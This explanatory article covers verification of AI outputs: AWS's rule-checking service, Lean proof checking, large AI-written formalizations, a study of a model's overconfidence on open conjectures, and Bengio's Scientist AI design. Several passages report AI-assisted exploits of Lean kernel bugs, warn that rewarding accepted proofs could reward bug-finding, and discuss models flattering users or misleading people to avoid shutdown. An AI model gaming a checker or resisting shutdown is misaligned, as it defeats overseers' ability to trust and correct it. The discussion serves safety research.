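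| SelfCheckGPT (compares repeated answers) | 93.0% | 89.2% | 86.3% | 118 |
| LINC (an earlier system that uses logic) | 99.9% | 98.7% | 6.6% | 1 |

With the default threshold, the AWS system wrongly approved answers in 10 of 1,689 cases, so it avoided this error in 99.4% of them. It failed to confirm 962 of 1,131 correct answers, or 85%. LINC was the only other method above 99% on the first measure, but it could not translate 696 of the 1,689 cases.

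A system can score high on soundness by approving very few answers. A program that approved a random 3% of these answers without reading them would also score 99%, and one that approved none would score 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also report the share of correct answers that were approved. The AWS system does much better than chance. Of its 179 approvals, 10 were wrong, compared with about 59 if it had picked them at random.

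An and colleagues chose soundness because their customers, who run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day, want to know how likely any given request is to end in a false approval. A customer who sees an approved answer wants to know how often approved answers are right. In this test, 94.4% were, so about one approval in 18 was wrong. That percentage depends on how accurate the chatbot is. If the checking system's error rates stayed the same, about 99% of its approvals would be right for a chatbot that answers correctly 90% of the time, but only 89% for one that is correct half the time.

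The logical method compares less favorably with language models used as judges. With a single translation, the AWS system performed about as well as three unanimous judges, so much of its lead at the default setting comes from requiring translations to agree. A single judge with extended reasoning was right in 92.7% of its approvals and confirmed almost four times as many correct answers as the AWS system. It also approved 8.8% of the wrong answers, compared with 1.8% for the AWS system. The AWS system is the better choice if a false approval would be very harmful and staff can handle the many answers it doesn't confirm.

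These rates are rough because the ten false approvals came from only 186 wrong examples, each judged three times. An and colleagues also note that altered answers may not resemble the errors language models really make. They have not published their altered dataset, so outsiders cannot repeat the test exactly.

AWS's launch post for the service, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), does not define "verification accuracy". Accuracy normally means the share of all verdicts that are right. By that measure the system scored 42.4% at its default setting, because it failed to confirm many correct answers. The post appeared about three months before the paper and may refer to a different test. "Up to 99%" also describes the best result, while the paper's "exceeds 99%" describes an average over all decisions.

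### Where the proof begins and ends

A "valid" verdict depends on four things, and the solver proves only one of them.

| What must be right | Who or what is responsible | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The policy is correct and up to date | The company | None from the service |
| The rules match the policy | A language model, corrected by people | Review and tests |
| The translation matches the question and answer | Several language models | Agreement among them |
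| The verdict follows from the rules and the translation | The solver | Logical proof |

Suppose the language model had translated "at least 12 months" as "more than 12 months" in both rules. An employee with exactly 12 months' service asks about leave, and the chatbot answers that the employee doesn't qualify. The solver correctly proves this answer from the mistranslated rules, so the verdict is "valid" even though the answer is false. The two rules don't contradict each other, so the solver can't detect the error. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) gives a starker example, in which a formula and a version with its inequality reversed both receive the verdict "satisfiable".

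Unless the solver had a bug, the ten false approvals in An and colleagues' test must also have come from an error in one of the translations or from wrong labels in the test data.

No proof can show that a translation into logic is correct, because ordinary language has no exact meaning to compare the formula with. In *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, Raza and Milic-Frayling make this point and propose testing each rule on concrete examples. One of their puzzles states that Stacy does not repair any type of machine that Yolanda repairs. A language model wrote a faulty rule that required only that there be some type they don't both repair, instead of ruling out every shared type. The model also wrote an example that the rule should forbid, in which both repair televisions. The solver found that the faulty rule allowed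 this example, and the model could then correct the rule.

Using GPT-4, this method verified 21.7% of its answers to logic questions from American law school admission tests. Of these, 94% matched the test's answer key, and all of them did after Raza and Milic-Frayling corrected errors in the key. On four other collections, the method verified between 25% and 75% of answers, and nearly all of those were right.

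Testing with examples can still miss an error. In the leave policy, the faulty rules would give the right answer for an employee with 18 months' service, who qualifies, and for one with three months, who doesn't. Only an example with exactly 12 months' service would reveal the mistake.

### Checking that rules mean what people intended

People are not very good at checking formal rules by reading them. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2026) reports a study in which 41 software engineers and graduate students examined access policies, the rules that determine who can open which files in a company's cloud storage. These policies are already formal, so the study did not test the translation from ordinary language. In one task, several narrow rules distracted from a broad one that opened every storage area. In the other, participants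 compared two policies that looked different but allowed the same access.

They first worked from the policy's code, then repeated the tasks with a tool called PolicySummarizer. The tool calculates everything a policy allows and expresses it as a text pattern, which can be thousands of characters long. A language model shortens the pattern, and the tool counts how many file names match both versions. If the overlap is below a threshold chosen by the user, the tool shows the exact version instead.

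| Task | Correct from the code | Correct with PolicySummarizer |
|---|---|---|
| List everything the policy gives access to | 25 of 41 | 41 of 41 |
| Name one exposed location outside the reports area | 29 of 41 | 35 of 41 |
| List what the second policy newly allows (nothing) | 18 of 41 | 39 of 41 |
| List what the second policy no longer allows (nothing) | 16 of 41 | 38 of 41 |

Some of the gain may be due to practice, because everyone used the tool second, on the same policies. Vatsa and colleagues estimated that practice alone would have raised the first score to about 33 and the last two to 30 or less, so the tool probably explains most of the improvement. The smaller gain, in naming an exposed location, could be due to chance.

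Asking a language model to explain the rules would be a poor substitute. Vatsa and colleagues had models describe policies and then rebuild them from their own descriptions. For the reasoning models, descriptions of the original and rebuilt policies were more than 90% similar, but between 36% and 94% of the rebuilt policies allowed the same access as the originals, depending on the model. They correctly predicted whether a policy would allow a given request only 59% to 68% of the time. These models are no longer current, but the results show that a model can explain a policy fluently without understanding it exactly.

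The study suggests that reviewers should see what a set of rules leads to as well as the rules. The mistake in the faulty leave policy would be much easier to notice in the sentence "full-time employees qualify from month 13" than in the symbol `>`. The situations that AWS's solver generates serve a similar purpose, but they show one case at a time. With either method, a person still has to know what the policy was meant to allow.

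Human review also improved AWS's own results. An and colleagues spent several person-hours correcting the rules for Ryanair's refund policy, then tested the original and corrected rules on 62 statements and answers.

| Rules | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 11 of 44 | 2 of 18 |
| Corrected by people | 20 of 44 | 0 of 18 |

The tests included so few wrong answers that the system could have approved none of them even if its actual false-approval rate were as high as 15%. Only about a third of the tests were kept aside while people corrected the rules, so the corrected version had an advantage on some of the rest. The review also exposed gaps in the policy, which, for example, covered deaths before the day of travel but not on the day.

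### Limits in use

According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service works only in "detect mode", which means it reports its findings but doesn't block anything. Software built by the company using the service has to decide whether to show an answer, rewrite it or pass it to a person. If the developer ignores the findings, customers will see any invalid answers.

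A "valid" verdict also covers only what the policy's variables can express. AWS gives the example of a student who claims to be allowed to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the service may return "valid". It may list "fake" among the parts it could not translate, so developers need to check that list even when the verdict is "valid".

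The service supports only American English and accepts source documents of up to 50,000 characters, although users can split longer ones. It needs the complete answer before it starts, so a chatbot can't display text as the model writes it. An and colleagues measured an average delay of 5 to 15 seconds. Calculations with exponents or irrational numbers may exceed the solver's limits, and tables, cross-references and unstated assumptions often require human correction. The service doesn't detect manipulated input or off-topic answers.

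The service fails to confirm many answers, and rewriting them recovers some. An and colleagues gave a language model the solver's findings and let it revise each rejected answer. On human-corrected policies from six businesses, the share of answers that the system itself judged valid rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds. But repeated attempts also make it more likely that a faulty translation will let a wrong answer through. The ConditionalQA test included 14 questions that the documents didn't answer. The AWS system approved an answer to one of them after up to ten rounds. Three language model judges voting together approved answers to nine, and the other three methods approved answers to all 14.

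In December 2026, AWS previewed Greenlight, which does enforce rules. It is for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as issuing refunds. ETV Bharat's *AWS re:Invent 20926* (2026) reports that Greenlight turns plain-language instructions into rules that software can check separately from the model. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils Ergo AI Model and Agent Security Tools at AWS re:Invent* (2026) reports that the enforcement engine runs outside the agent's environment and that Delta Air Lines is working with Greenlight on flight rebooking. Translating the instructions accurately matters even more here, because a wrongly encoded rule could stop a legitimate refund or allow an improper one.

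### The conjecture that certainty limits scope

AWS's system can prove answers only about the subjects its rules cover, while a language model will answer almost anything. Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, proposes that all AI systems face a trade-off of this kind, and expresses it as

C × S ≤ k.

C is certainty, which is 1 minus the system's highest chance of error on any input. S is scope, the sum of the Kolmogorov complexities of the system's sets of possible inputs and possible outputs. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. The constant k is between 0 and 1 and is the same for every "sufficiently expressive" system. A system that is provably never wrong has C = 1, so its scope could be at most k. Any system with a larger scope would sometimes be wrong, however well its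 developers trained it.

Floridi supports the conjecture with established results. For example, more expressive logical languages generally make deduction slower or impossible to complete, no procedure can verify every program, and reliably learning richer concepts takes more examples. These results show that certainty becomes harder to achieve as problems get broader, but they don't imply the formula. Floridi recommends building systems with a small verified core inside a broader, less certain layer. For example, a self-driving car could combine proven braking software with a neural network that interprets camera images.

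In *Epistemic Trade-Off*, Immediato (2025) objected that no general method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, so engineers could not measure a system's scope or apply the formula. Immediato also argued that certainty and scope depend on the people and setting around a system as well as on the machine itself.

A second paper, *No Universal Hyperbola* (Immediato, 2025), disproves the formula for both standard versions of Kolmogorov complexity. In one version, every description is at least one bit long, so the inputs and outputs together have a scope S of at least 2. A pocket calculator that never errs has C = 1, so its C × S is at least 2, which is more than k. In the other version, one can choose a finite set of outputs whose shortest description is arbitrarily long, decide which output is correct for each input, and store the answers in a table. The table is always right, so C = 1, while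 S can be arbitrarily large.

The disproof is sound. A larger k would not fix the formula, because the table's scope can exceed any fixed number. Floridi could reply that a table of answers is not "sufficiently expressive", but the paper defines that term only loosely.

The two measures also fail to capture what Floridi wants to compare. A very short program can list every text of up to 1,000 characters, so a chatbot that accepts any such text could have a small S for its inputs, even though the number of possible inputs is enormous. And a system that always gets one question wrong has C = 0, even if it answers every other question correctly.

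The informal idea remains plausible, since a proof requires a precise definition of a correct answer, and many questions don't have one. But the Ryanair test shows that certainty and coverage can improve together. Correcting the rules reduced false approvals and nearly doubled the share of correct answers that the system could confirm. AWS's service resembles the design Floridi recommends, with a solver as the verified core and language models around it. However, every question and answer reaches the solver through those models, so the solver cannot protect against their mistakes.

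## Machine-checked proofs in Lean

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof. Microsoft developed it in the early 2010s to verify software, and mathematicians soon adopted it, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. A proof assistant depends mainly on one translation, that of the theorem's statement, whereas Amazon's service translates every question and answer.

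Lean now also checks proofs that are too long for anyone to read. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, found with the help of the model Claude. He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean code, without a conventional written proof. The next day, the non-profit that develops Lean said it had run the code through the checker and had "full confidence" in the result.

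### A theorem and its proof

This Lean code states and proves that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by rw [hk, hm, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first three lines are the statement. It takes two natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), a and b, and two hypotheses, `ha` and `hb`. The symbol ∃ means "there is", so `ha` means that a is twice some number k, and `hb` that b is twice some number m. The third line is the conclusion, that a + b is twice some number n.

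The last three lines are the proof. The first two name the numbers k and m. The final line uses k + m as the number n, then shows that a + b equals 2(k + m) by replacing a with 2k and b with 2m and multiplying out the bracket.

Lean expands these commands into a complete proof in which every step uses a basic rule of logic, a definition, an axiom or a theorem already proved. A small program called the kernel checks each step. The proof would fail if the final line used k + m + 1.

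The kernel checks a proof the same way whether a person or a language model wrote it. A model can try thousands of wrong proofs without making a false theorem more likely to pass, as long as the kernel has no bugs and the statement stays the same.

### What readers still have to trust

A reader who accepts a Lean proof relies on the kernel, the axioms and the definitions, and on the formal statement matching what the mathematician meant.

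The kernel has had bugs. On July 22, 2026, the developers fixed one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes (Lean, 2026), a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could get any theorem accepted, even a false one. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that exploited another kernel bug. (The conjecture is that if you keep halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding 1, you always reach 1.) The developers say they issued a fix one hour after receiving a report (quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*).

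Programmers have written other versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the rest. Checking a proof with several versions protects well against accidents but less well against attacks, because a single file can exploit a different bug in each. Kumar demonstrated this with nanoda, a separate checker, as Lean (2026) acknowledges in the notes for the second fix. An honest proof is very unlikely to trigger such bugs by chance, but a developer who rewards an AI system for every accepted proof could also be rewarding it for finding them.

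Axioms are statements that a proof may use without proving them. Most mathematics in Lean rests on three standard ones. Anyone can add more, but a proof that relies on a bad one is worthless. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) states the classification of finite simple groups using an axiom called `omitted`, which proves any statement. The purpose was to record theorems without their proofs, but a reader who knew only that Lean had accepted the file might have thought that it proved the classification. The command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom a theorem depends on, would have revealed `omitted`.

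The same command exposes a joke proof in Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The joke proof used a Lean function that extracts part of a text. When the starting position was extremely large, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, but its compiled code gave the whole text. Trail of Bits, a security company, proved the first result by ordinary reasoning and the second by running the code. Together, the results implied that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from such a contradiction. The kernel was not at fault. A proof that runs compiled code needs an extra axiom that the compiler is right, and the command listed this axiom.

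Definitions can also differ from what a reader expects. *The Herzog–Schönheim Conjecture for Solvable Groups* (2026) concerns groups, which are collections of transformations such as the rotations of a cube. The conjecture is that if shifted copies of smaller groups divide a group into two or more pieces without overlapping, at least two of the smaller groups have the same index. A smaller group's index is the number of copies needed to fill the whole group. Mathlib, Lean's main library of definitions and theorems, gives an infinite index the value 0. Two smaller groups with infinite index would therefore count as having the same index, and the theorem would hold trivially. The paper rules this out by proving that every index in such a division is finite. It comes with a short file containing only the formal statement, so mathematicians can check the statement without reading the proof.

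Even a one-line theorem can be unfaithful to its intended meaning. Rute (2025) gave the example `1/2 < 1` on the Lean community's forum. Lean treats the numbers here as natural numbers by default, and division of natural numbers drops the remainder. So 1/2 is 0, and the theorem states only that 0 is less than 1.

People may have only the statement left to check. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the first half of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks for a rigorous mathematical basis for equations that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five external physicists checked whether the Lean version corresponded to the problem. They approved it in November, but wrote that "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page proof in ordinary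 language.

### One hundred conjectures

With proof assistants, researchers can test a model's confidence on unsolved problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses calculus to study curved shapes. The model was to choose 50 little-known conjectures and 50 better-known ones, including only those it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two sessions. On August 12, 2026, it gave each one a probability of success between 50% and 99%.

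Several copies of the model then worked on the problems until September 1, searching the literature and running calculations. A separate copy reviewed each claimed solution, and Lean later checked a formal version of it.

Khaitan and colleagues removed eight of the 100 problems because they turned out to have solutions already, although the model had listed five of those eight as open. They also removed five others whose written statements were faulty. On the remaining 87, the model's average forecast was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine (10.3%).

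| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.351, worse than the 0.25 for forecasting 50% on every problem. Most of the error came from the forecasts being too high overall. Lowering them all by 51 percentage points would have reduced the score to about 0.087, only slightly better than the 0.093 for a constant forecast of 10.3%, and nobody could have known the right correction in advance.

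The forecasts were more useful for choosing which problems to try first, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and five of the other 70. This evidence is weak because there were only nine successes, and five of them came from two groups of closely related problems, each solved with a shared argument. The true AUROC could be barely above chance.

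Letting the model choose the problems probably made its overconfidence look worse. A model that picks the problems it considers most promising will tend to pick ones it overrates, so its forecasts might be more accurate on problems someone else chose. On the other hand, the problems were supposed to take one or two sessions, and the model had almost three weeks.

One recurring mistake was to treat a plausible first step as nearly a complete proof. For example, the model estimated that it had an 85% chance of proving a conjecture about a surface called the critical hyperbolic catenoid. It reduced the conjecture to two conditions on the signs of certain quantities, and Lean confirmed the reduction, but the model could not prove that the conditions hold.

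### Correct proofs of the wrong statements

The model also answered two of the faulty problems by exploiting conditions that the written versions left out. One problem concerned an equation with a parameter a. The conjecture was that when a lies outside a certain range, every solution f of a particular kind is quadratic. The equation contains the rates of change of a quantity raised to the power a. When a is 0, the result of raising the quantity to that power is always 1, so its rates of change are all 0 and every function satisfies the equation. The model's counterexample was f = ½(x² + y²) + x⁴, which is not quadratic because of the x⁴ term. It refutes the written statement, which should have excluded a = 0, but not the conjecture that the mathematicians intended.

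The other problem was about varifolds, generalised surfaces whose parts can carry weights. The original conjecture requires whole-number weights. The researchers' version omitted this condition, and the model built a counterexample from an infinite stack of planes with fractional weights.

Lean correctly accepted both proofs, because they prove the statements as written. Khaitan and colleagues counted the answers as failures, which required knowing what the original conjectures were meant to say. The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement matches its intended meaning.

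The proofs of the nine genuine solutions have a different limitation. They assume some facts as explicit hypotheses because Mathlib lacks much of geometric analysis, including varifolds. For example, one proof shows that a result about magnetic fields on large regions follows from a compactness lemma, which ensures that a sequence of approximate solutions has a limit, but it assumes the lemma without proving it.

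The paper's abstract mentions such assumptions for "a couple of questions", but its appendix lists them for eight of the nine solutions. The ninth introduces some standard formulas as definitions. Several of the assumed facts are classical results, so relying on them is reasonable, but Lean has not checked them. The command `#print axioms` does not show these assumptions because they are hypotheses in the theorem's own statement. For these files, it lists only the three standard axioms. The two answers that failed needed no such hypotheses.

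Khaitan and colleagues also checked faithfulness by back-translation. One language model translated each Lean statement into literal English, with instructions not to correct anything that looked wrong. A second model compared this translation with the original problem and listed any differences, such as a missing hypothesis or a changed conclusion. They checked 13 problems this way: the nine with solutions, the two with failed answers and two solved before the forecasts.

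On earlier drafts, this check caught two errors. One Lean statement omitted the change of scale between two sets of coordinates, which would have left one of its hypotheses without any real content. The statement about varifolds omitted the part of its conclusion saying that the weights were not whole numbers. The researchers corrected both, and the second model then judged all 13 statements faithful. These included the two failed answers, so back-translation did not catch the conditions missing from the problems themselves. Language models did both the translating and the judging, so they may have missed some of the same errors.

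### Proofs longer than anyone can check

The largest formalization of 2026 concerned the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that van Doorn had stated with the `omitted` axiom. Every finite group breaks down into simple groups, much as whole numbers break down into primes, and the classification lists all the finite simple groups. They belong to several infinite families, apart from 26 exceptions. About 100 mathematicians proved the theorem in more than 500 articles, totaling roughly 15,000 pages.

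Mistakes are hard to avoid in a proof of this size. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but a large gap remained until Aschbacher and Smith closed it with 1,221 more pages in 2004, as Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) recounts.

According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents that wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem, about 43.1 million lines long, in 24 days. The work exposed many errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries or missing hypotheses, but 34 deviations from the published record were more substantial.

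The most serious error was in John Walter's 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the classification depends on. Walter had claimed that applying a certain operation to any group in a family always gives another member of the family. The agents found a counterexample, PSL₂(49), for which the operation gives a group that Walter's definition excludes. Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, who had worked on the original classification, helped plan a different route based on an idea of Solomon's from 1976. Axiom's system then proved the new theorem this route required.

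Cook (2026) points out in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem and the classification are both true, and only the proof was wrong. Someone who checked only the conclusion of the 1986 paper would have found no error, but Lean rejects a proof if any step fails.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib, in 11 days. The finished proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. People gave only occasional short mathematical instructions, such as which theorem to prioritise.

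The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and a program called a comparator confirmed that its statement matches the one already in Mathlib. The statement is also easy to check because it involves only whole numbers, addition and powers. To check the statement of the classification, a reader needs correct definitions of all the groups on the list.

Neither formalization proved a new main theorem. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project at Imperial College London to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, said that we learn nothing about mathematics from Anthropic's result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Mathematicians had already accepted Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof. But Buzzard also told Anthropic that such techniques will help to root out errors in published mathematics and to check proofs written by language models, which now takes people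 a lot of costly work.

Large formalizations also supply definitions and theorems for later work. In November 2026, Axiom announced a Lean version of the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebraic geometry and related subjects. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that this version fills one of the biggest gaps in formalized mathematics. Similar work in geometric analysis would let mathematicians use Lean to prove facts that Khaitan and colleagues had to assume.

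### Proofs about programs

Lean can check arguments outside mathematics if somebody states them precisely enough. Joseph Tooby-Smith, a physicist at the University of Bath, tried to formalize a widely cited 2006 paper on an extended theory of the Higgs particle. The paper gave a condition that was supposed to guarantee stability. Newsbomb's *Για πρώτη φορά, υπολογιστής εντοπίζει σφάλμα σε σημαντική μελέτη φυσικής* reports that Tooby-Smith found a case that meets the condition but is not stable. This settles what follows from the theory's equations, but only experiments can show whether those equations describe nature.

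Software is a better fit because a program is already a formal text. Mehta notes that engineers formally verify chip designs and that researchers in France have used formal verification to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits. As with Amazon's rule checker, the benefits rules have to match the law for the results to be right.

A proof about a program shows that the program meets a specification, a precise description of what it should do. The proof also assumes a model of the machine that runs the program. *Who Watches the Watchers* discusses lean-zip, a library for compressing files that ten AI agents wrote in Lean and proved correct. Tests later revealed two bugs that the proofs did not cover. One allowed a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker makes a program unusable, and nobody had written a specification that ruled this out. The other was a heap overflow, in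 which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. This bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports Lean programs while they run.

A program can have such bugs even when its proof is correct. Suppose the specification is that compressing a file and then decompressing it returns the original. A program could do this for every possible file and still use up all the computer's memory when opening a damaged archive, because the specification covers only archives that the program itself has made and does not limit memory use. Engineers could add requirements for both and prove that the program meets them, but they would have to think of those requirements first.

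The model of the machine leaves out memory, as the heap overflow shows. In the logic, storing a value just produces a new value. For a proof about a program to hold on a real computer, the runtime, compiler, operating system and processor must all behave as the model assumes. The joke proof of Fermat's Last Theorem relied on a mismatch of this kind, between a function's definition and its compiled code. Engineers can verify some of these layers too, but a proof about a chip's design still assumes that the chip was manufactured correctly and has not worn out.

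### Why a drug's effect remains a premise

Facts about the physical world can appear in a Lean proof only as assumptions. Consider a patient with a blood pressure of at most 150 who takes a drug that lowers it by at least 12 points:

```
theorem below_140 (before after : ℚ)
    (reading : before ≤ 150)
    (effect : after ≤ before - 12) :
    after < 140 := by linarith
```

The symbol ℚ stands for fractions, and `linarith` combines the inequalities. The new pressure is at most 150 − 12 = 138, so the proof is valid. But if the drug lowers this patient's pressure by only 5 points, the result may be 145. The theorem is still true, because it applies only when both hypotheses hold, and `effect` is false in this case.

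Lean could not prove `effect` for a real patient, however much computing power it had. Logic alone cannot settle whether the drug works, so the evidence has to come from observing people who take it. Lean could check the statistics of a clinical trial, for example by proving that a method of analysis has a stated error rate under certain assumptions, but it could not show that the staff assigned patients to treatments at random or recorded the results honestly.

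Writing `effect` as an axiom would make the theorem look simpler by removing the assumption from its statement, but readers would then have to find the assumption with `#print axioms`. They would still need the trial to justify it.

A proof can still show how much confidence the premises justify. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the drug lowers a patient's pressure by at least 12 points, and a 95% chance that the patient's actual pressure beforehand was at most 150. The chance that at least one of these premises is false is at most 10% + 5% = 15%, even if the errors are related, so the conclusion is at least 85% likely to be true. Lean can check this calculation too, but the 90% and the 95% have to come from measurements.

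## Scientist AI and public evidence trails: two proposals

Testing a system's confidence, or setting the cutoff for a statistical guarantee, requires knowing the right answers to a sample of questions. That becomes a problem when an AI system answers questions that nobody else can. Two proposals are meant to make such a system reliable anyway. Scientist AI is a design for a predictor that estimates what is true and has no goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build it, according to Time's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has sketched public tools that would trace a claim back to its evidence and record how often the claim's author has been right.

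### Averaging over explanations

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide Scientist AI into two parts. A world model proposes theories about what causes what, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. They argue that a theory can be short even when its consequences are hard to work out, just as the rules of Go fit on a page of code but playing well takes a large neural network. They therefore expect the world model to need relatively little real data. The world model can also generate practice examples for the inference machine.

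The weight of each theory depends on two things. Its prior probability halves with every extra bit needed to write it down, which favours simple theories. Its likelihood is the probability of the observed data if the theory is true. Multiplying the two and scaling the results to add up to 1 gives P(theory | data), the theory's probability given the data. The probability of an answer is then an average over all theories:

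P(answer | data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | theory).

Suppose hospital records show that patients who took a new drug ended up with lower blood pressure. One theory is that the drug lowers it. Another is that doctors mostly gave the drug to patients who were also changing their diet, and the diet made the difference. Suppose the chance that the drug will help a patient who keeps the same diet is 90% under the first theory and 10% under the second. If the theories are equally simple and fit the records equally well, the overall chance is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 50%. Ordinary training can produce a network that relies on just one theory and so answers 90% or 10%.

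Now a small trial finds no effect. If this result has a probability of 10% under the first theory and 80% under the second, the theories' weights become 1/9 and 8/9, and the answer falls to about 19%.

Real questions involve too many theories to list, so a neural network has to approximate the average. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version of the design, in which this network is called the Predictor. The Predictor can answer at once or use a second network, the Explainer, which proposes statements that bear on the question, such as "the treated patients also changed their diet". The Predictor estimates how likely each statement is and averages over several sets of them. Users can read the statements as an explanation of the result.

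### What people say and what is true

Language models learn to continue text, so a falsehood that people often write counts as a good continuation. Scientist AI's training data would distinguish "someone said X" from "X is true". Before training, software would rewrite every source as a list of statements. Direct measurements, program outputs and proved theorems would count as facts. Almost everything else would become a record that a named source made a claim at a certain time. For example, the Flat Earth Society's false claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards would become a true record that the society's website made that claim in 2025.

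The truth of the claim is a separate, unobserved variable, and the Explainer must always include it among the possible causes of the record. In Jake Moffatt's case, one possible cause of the chatbot's promise is that Air Canada allowed refunds after travel, and another is that the chatbot generated a false answer. The airline's page makes the second far more likely. Google's researchers made a similar distinction for facts on web pages. Scientist AI would extend it to any statement in ordinary language, and would also consider why the speaker made the statement.

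### Why the predictor has no goals

A system with goals can have reasons other than truth for giving an answer. Developers commonly reward language models for answers that people approve of, which encourages flattery. Almost any goal is also easier to achieve if the system stays on, so a capable system might mislead people who could switch it off. Even accuracy is risky as a long-term goal. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues point out that a system rewarded for long-run forecast accuracy could gain by making the world more predictable.

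Scientist AI would therefore learn from a fixed set of data, and its training would reward only how well its probabilities match what the data support. Events that follow an answer would never affect that round of training, though they could become ordinary data for a later version. The Predictor would also keep no memory between questions, which would make long plans harder to carry out. The central requirement, which LawZero calls consequence invariance, is that training must not favour one predictor over another because of the effects of its answers.

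Some forecasts change what they predict. Suppose that forecasting a 5% chance of a bank failing keeps customers calm and the chance stays at 5%, while forecasting a 90% chance starts a run on the bank and raises the chance to 90%. Either forecast would be correct once published, so a predictor that could choose between them would have power over the outcome. In the 2026 design, separate code makes this choice using explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the less harmful forecast.

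The same code includes a guardrail that uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer, compared with withholding it, would raise the odds of a specified harm. The guardrail blocks the answer if the increase is too large. Increases too small to block can still accumulate. If each of 1,000 answers raised the odds by 1% and the effects multiplied, the odds would rise about 21,000-fold. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that users would also have to set a limit for the whole series of answers.

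### What the guarantees cover

The theorem in the 2026 paper concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that raises the odds of a specified harm beyond a set limit despite the guardrail. It states that

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of randomly initialised predictors with similar error. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance that a trained predictor is dangerous would be at most one in 10,000.

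The proof is only a few lines long, and its conclusion depends on R and C being small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and all were independent, the probability of all 10,000 errors would be 10 to the power of −20,000. They offer this figure only as a sense of scale, since the theorem doesn't assume independence. But if one misconception about what harms vulnerable people caused all 10,000 errors, they would be at least as likely as that misconception.

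They argue that C should be small because nothing in the training rewards harm. Nobody can calculate either number in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors would show that R is large, but failing to find any would not prove that it is small. Randomly initialised networks almost never have errors as low as trained ones, so sampling them would reveal little about low-error networks, which matter most.

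| Claim | What it requires | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Training rarely produces a dangerous predictor | Small R and C | Whether they are small in any real system |
| Answers approach the correct average for the available data | Unlimited computation | How much computation is enough |
| Questions that the data can settle get the right answer | Unlimited computation and ever more informative data | Which practical questions these are |

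Only the theorem in the first row applies to a system with finite training. The other two claims also assume that the network interprets statements as people intend them and that a correct theory is among those it can consider. Many questions, such as what somebody intended, may never have a settled answer in the data, and for these the design can at best give the right probability. Unlike a statistical guarantee, none of the claims gives an error rate for an actual system's answers.

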